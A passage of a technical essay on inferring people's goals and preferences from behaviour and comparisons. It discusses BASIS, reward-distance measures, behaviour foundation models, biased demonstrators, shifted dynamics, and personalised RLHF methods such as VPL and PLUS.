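If a method infers double the true reward $r$, its squared error is $(2r - r)^2 = r^2$. A method that infers zero everywhere has the same error, $(0 - r)^2 = r^2$, but the doubled reward ranks every policy correctly, while the zero reward cannot rank any. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be very close by this kind of measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, as with a tiny reward for red fruit and an equally tiny penalty for it.

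Fairer measures were available. Garg and colleagues reported the correlation between their inferred rewards and the true ones, which was 0.99 on a simulated hopping robot. Correlation ignores the scale and any constant added to every reward. Gleave and colleagues went further with a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, and then computes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

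where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards. $D$ is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Skalse and colleagues later showed that EPIC does not bound the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, at least as they define that loss, and proposed measures that do. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also takes it as a requirement that rewards differing only by shaping count as equivalent.

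Knowing the right scale is a real advantage for BASIS, because a learner needs the scale to weigh one goal against another. But the reward error doesn't separate what the learner knew beforehand from what it learned by watching.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much of BASIS's accuracy could come from prior knowledge. Suppose each practice task gives a reward of 1 for one of three fruits, with each fruit rewarded equally often, and the new demonstrator's true reward is 0.8 for red and 0.2 for orange. If practice went perfectly, BASIS starts from the average of the practice rewards and predicts ⅓ for any fruit. Its squared error is then 0.22 on a red fruit and 0.02 on an orange one. A method that starts by predicting zero has errors of 0.64 and 0.04. Averaged over a mix of 80% red and 20% orange, BASIS's error is about a third of the other method's before either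 has seen the demonstrator act. Only further reductions in its error reflect what BASIS learned from the demonstrator.

### How new the goals were

No practice task had the same reward as the demonstrator's, so the goals were new in that sense. The fruit goal was still very close to what the learner had practised. If the 80/20 preference refers to the reward for each fruit, the new reward is 0.8 times the red task's plus 0.2 times the orange task's. A learner that had fitted the practice rewards exactly could represent it without any change to $\phi$:

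$$\phi^\top(0.8\,w_{\text{red}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{orange}}) = 0.8\,r_{\text{red}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{orange}}$$

The learner still has to infer these weights from behaviour, but the practice rewards ensure that a correct set of weights exists. The experiment would be much harder if the demonstrator wanted red fruit to stay at 80% of the total it had picked. The reward for the next fruit would then depend on the fruit already picked, which no weighted sum of the practice rewards could express.

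The driving goals recombine targets that can take any value, and here the shape of the reward matters. Suppose the learner has practised driving at 20 and 30 metres per second, and the new driver wants 28. If the penalty for missing a target is the square of the miss, the practised rewards are enough:

$$-0.2\,(v-20)^2 - 0.8\,(v-30)^2 = -(v-28)^2 - 16$$

Apart from a constant, this is the reward for a target of 28. If the penalty is instead the size of the miss, $|v-20|$ or $|v-30|$, no weighted sum of the two has its peak at 28. With the same weights as before, the best speed is 30. BASIS would then have to learn cumulants that contain more information than the practised rewards, and whether it does depends on the network and the other practice tasks. Success with this penalty would be stronger evidence that the learner can build goals it has not practised.

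The evidence is also limited because the experiments centre on one new goal in each environment. Repeating the training with 10 seeds shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run, but the goal stayed the same each time. Results could be quite different for a goal further from the practice tasks.

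## What learning a person's preferences this way would require

Abdulhai and colleagues hope that IRL will let assistants infer what people want and help them get it. For BASIS to do this, the person's goal would have to lie within the learned basis, the person's mistakes would have to be random, and the environment would have to work as it did during practice. In the simulated experiments, the environment never changed and the demonstrators were artificial agents, so the results show little about what happens when these conditions fail.

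### The goal must lie within the basis

A household robot might have practised fetching things quickly and without breaking them, while its owner mostly wants quiet in the evenings. If the robot's cumulants don't represent noise, BASIS may wrongly infer that the owner dislikes speed.

Abdulhai and colleagues say the method is limited by the need to design relevant pre-training tasks. For a driving simulator, an engineer can probably list what drivers care about. In somebody's home, designing the tasks comes close to the original problem, because the designer has to guess what people might want before the learner can find out what a particular person wants.

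Behaviour foundation models avoid the need for reward functions by learning the features from records of exploratory behaviour. In a common version, described by Tu, Chiang and colleagues in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the model represents each state by features $\phi(s)$ and each task by a short vector $z$, which serves the same purpose as the preference vector in BASIS. During training, the model generates tasks by drawing $z$ at random and learns a policy for each. Pirotta and colleagues showed in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024) how to infer $z$ from a few demonstrations. The first guess at $z$ is the average of the features along the demonstrated path. The learner then adjusts $z$ until the corresponding policy matches the recorded actions, which takes about a minute on simulated robots.

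This removes the need to write practice rewards, but the features may still be unable to represent some goals. Tu and colleagues note that the usual least-squares fit for $z$ then reconstructs the reward with errors, and performance drops. These errors can fall on the most valuable states. If 95 out of 100 states are nearly worthless and five are valuable, a fit can achieve a low average error by getting the 95 right, even if it gets the five wrong.

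Tu and colleagues reduce the damage by also pushing the reconstructed rewards of valuable states above those of the rest. This improved results on 60 of 65 tasks across two sets of simulated bodies. But their method starts from a known reward function, which someone observing a person doesn't have. Reward-free training may also lose features people care about, because it favours features that help predict where an agent will go. These may not include the noise a robot makes on the way.

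Another reply is to learn the basis from other people. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the learner watches many agents with different goals in the same environment. It models how much each agent $i$ favours an action over a fixed reference action $a_0$ as a weighted sum of a few shared functions:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_{ik}\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

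The shared functions here describe tendencies in behaviour, which the method then converts into rewards. This requires assuming that some weighted average of the rewards in each state is known and is the same for everyone, much as economists assume they know the reward of one action.

The benefit is that an agent's behaviour in familiar places helps to predict its preferences elsewhere. A commuter who never takes the northern line still reveals something about speed and crowding, and other commuters show how those matter on the northern line. Tran and colleagues tested this with 128 agents and 500 decisions from each. They measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards in situations that an agent had never met but others had:

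| Environment | Shared basis | Each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Sorting the agents into four types did equally well on the highway, but reached only 0.24 and 0.35 in the other two environments. People's preferences may therefore be easier to capture as mixtures than as types if real people resemble these agents, which is far from certain. Tran and colleagues built the agents' rewards from four hidden preferences, which suits a small shared basis, and they write that "validation on real behavioral data remains open".

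Pooling data also helps less with unusual people. When Tran and colleagues deleted data from the agents that revealed most about one direction of preference, errors grew mainly in that direction. This did not happen when they deleted the same amount of data from other agents. If hardly anyone else in the data cares about quiet evenings, pooling does not help the robot learn that its owner does.

### The person's mistakes must be random

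BASIS assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, which means that their mistakes are random. Someone who makes the same mistake every time does not fit this model. In an essay on IRL with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

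In BASIS, the error would enter through the successor features. Suppose there are two cumulants, one for walking and one for getting a drink, and both weights start at zero. Staying at home brings neither. Going to the café brings $(1,0)$ in reality, but the person expects $(1,1)$. The learner initially gives each option a probability of one half, so when the person sets out, a step of size 1 changes the weights by

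$$(1,0) - \big[0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,0)\big] = (0.5,\,0)$$

The learner gives all the credit to walking. If it used the person's expectations instead, the change would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the drink would get half the credit. If the learner sees the person make the same mistake again, it infers an even stronger love of walking.

Biases cause similar problems even when the person has all the facts. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes gives a very high probability that Alice doesn't care about the task, because a rational person who cared would have started at once. When Alice finally does the work, the model treats all her behaviour as random, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting,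 a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs, never gives a high probability that Alice doesn't care.

A learner can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what the person wants. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly.

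A possible remedy is to first estimate what the person believes their actions will do, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. The person attempts several tasks with known rewards, and the learner looks for transition probabilities under which a soft-optimal agent would have acted as the person did. It then uses these instead of the real probabilities when it infers an unknown goal.

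Several tasks are necessary because a person's behaviour on a single task is too easy to explain. If they always try to reach the same spot, their actions are consistent with believing that every action leads there. When the target varies between tasks, the same beliefs have to explain why the person moves in different directions.

In one study, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the learner found that a slower version of the game explained their actions. It then used that version to work out where each player was trying to go and chose controls that would get there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to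 5.25.

The study is good evidence that people hold systematic false beliefs and that a learner can use those beliefs to help them. The assistance only required knowing where a player wanted to go next, so the study did not test inferring people's rewards. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated grid, where standard IRL failed when the demonstrator had false beliefs and succeeded once it had an estimate of those beliefs.

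Known rewards make it much easier to tell what a person wants from how well they pursue it. If both are unknown, someone who always picks red fruit may like red and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse this difficulty in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017). Reddy and colleagues cite this analysis when discussing a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together and did much worse than their own.

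BASIS could in principle add a stage like this, but the person would have to practise too, by really pursuing goals assigned to them. In the experiments' continuous tasks, a person's beliefs could be described with at most seven numbers, but everyday life would require far more. Estimating beliefs also would not help with Alice, because she was not mistaken about how the task worked.

### The environment must work as it did in practice

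Abdulhai and colleagues assume that every task has the same states and transition probabilities. Homes and roads change, however, and even small changes can add up. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, prove that if the transition probabilities at each step change by at most $\varepsilon$, the discounted distribution of states that a policy visits changes by at most

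$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Both changes are on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the limit is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

Behaviour foundation models make the same assumption of fixed dynamics as BASIS. Agrawal and colleagues tested them on simulated walking and running bodies, inferring each task from four demonstrations and then altering gravity, friction or motor strength, for example. Performance fell as the changes grew. To address this, they left the pre-trained model unchanged and inferred $z$ differently, searching for the $z$ that best imitates the demonstrator under the worst change within a set limit.

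The resulting policies performed better under large changes. Allowing for bigger changes slightly reduced performance when nothing had changed. Inference took five or ten minutes, depending on the version, compared with one minute for the ordinary method and over five hours for robust methods that learn each task separately.

This is encouraging for robots, but the experiments support only limited conclusions about people, for two reasons. The pre-trained model generated the demonstrations, so its basis could always express the behaviour. The method also tries to match what the demonstrator did under the old conditions, but people act differently when conditions change, as commuters do when their train line closes and they take another route.

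Predicting the new route requires a goal and a new plan. To test this in the simulated recommender system, Tran and colleagues showed agents less of their favourite genre and planned new behaviour from the inferred rewards. The results were about as good no matter how much time the agents spent in unfamiliar situations. Two methods that fitted each agent separately, one of them IQ-Learn, lost about 17 percentage points of return for every additional tenth of their time that agents spent in such situations. The planning used the exact rules of the changed environment, which a household robot would first have to learn.

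BASIS also infers a reward, so it could plan again if the rules changed. It would have to retrain $\psi$, which predicts the future under the old rules. The cumulants $\phi$ could also be wrong, because they depend on the state and action. If a reach that used to pick a fruit now often misses, $\phi$ will still count the fruit as picked.

### Asking people to compare

Jaques has since worked on inferring individual preferences from a different kind of evidence. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns to give each response a score $r$, so that

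$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)}$$

This is the soft-optimal rule with only two options. The usual reward model gives a response the same score for everyone. In a 2025 workshop talk, *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, Jaques objected that users' preferences differ. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, a single model rates the two about equally and suits neither group.

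Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model a second input, a vector $z$ that describes the user. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution $q$ over $z$. The reward model then scores responses for that $z$. Training adjusts both to maximise

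$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{user's choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's other choices. The second penalizes the encoder's output for moving far from a standard distribution $p(z)$, which makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few answers.

Like BASIS, Variational Preference Learning combines a shared model with a small description of each individual. Poddar and colleagues do not cite "Basis for Intentions", and the resemblance does not show that one method grew out of the other. Their method does not use successor features, and it learns from people's stated comparisons rather than their actions. When a user compares two responses from a language model, both are visible, so the learner need not infer what the user expected to happen later. But the user's false beliefs can still mislead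 the learner. Someone who prefers a confident wrong answer because they think it is right may look like someone who values confidence.

A learner that asks questions can also choose which ones to ask. It can offer a choice that involves green fruit, whereas BASIS has to wait for one to occur. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues picked the questions that would reveal most about $z$ and got the same performance from half as many questions.

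In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, and kept only cases where these led to different choices. Their method predicted 74.8% of the choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The method still predicted better than the single model when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at random, though the soft-optimal model already allows for random mistakes of this kind. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their users were synthetic and answered questions from a fixed survey.

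The advantage nearly vanished in a later comparison. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, again simulated users who valued helpfulness or honesty, but with different language models. Variational Preference Learning scored 58.4% and a single reward model 58.1%. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing everything about a user into a fixed-length vector loses too much information.

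Their own method, PLUS, uses a language model to write a short summary of the user's past conversations, which a reward model then uses to score responses. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, then reinforcement learning rewards the summariser for text that makes those predictions more accurate. PLUS scored 69.4% on the same test, about as high as a reward model given each user's values.

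Words also make it easier to describe preferences that did not come up in training. Nam and colleagues trained several methods on users who preferred cats or dogs and tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.7% of the choices and Variational Preference Learning 44.8%, slightly worse than guessing. This is a simple case of a goal outside the training tasks, and the summariser could handle it partly because its underlying language model had already been trained on text about rabbits. BASIS starts without such background knowledge. Users can also read a summary and might notice mistakes, which would be hard with 64 unlabelled weights. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries, but did not test this.

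Real people were much harder to predict. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Nam and colleagues trained models on data from 1,000 of these people and predicted their choices in new conversations. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time, Variational Preference Learning 60.4% and a single reward model 59.8%. Guessing would give 50%. All the personalised reward models did poorly on people who were not in the training data.

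The summaries sometimes helped other models predict which response a new person had preferred. With them, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them, so switching to a better general model improved accuracy more than adding information about the individual.

Nam and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o had a summary of the user, its responses beat its default ones in 72% of comparisons. A reward model, rather than the users themselves, judged the responses, using users' own ratings of what they value in an assistant. In Nam and colleagues' tests, a reward model given these ratings predicted people's real choices correctly 62.6% of the time, so the 72% is weak evidence that people would prefer the personalised responses.
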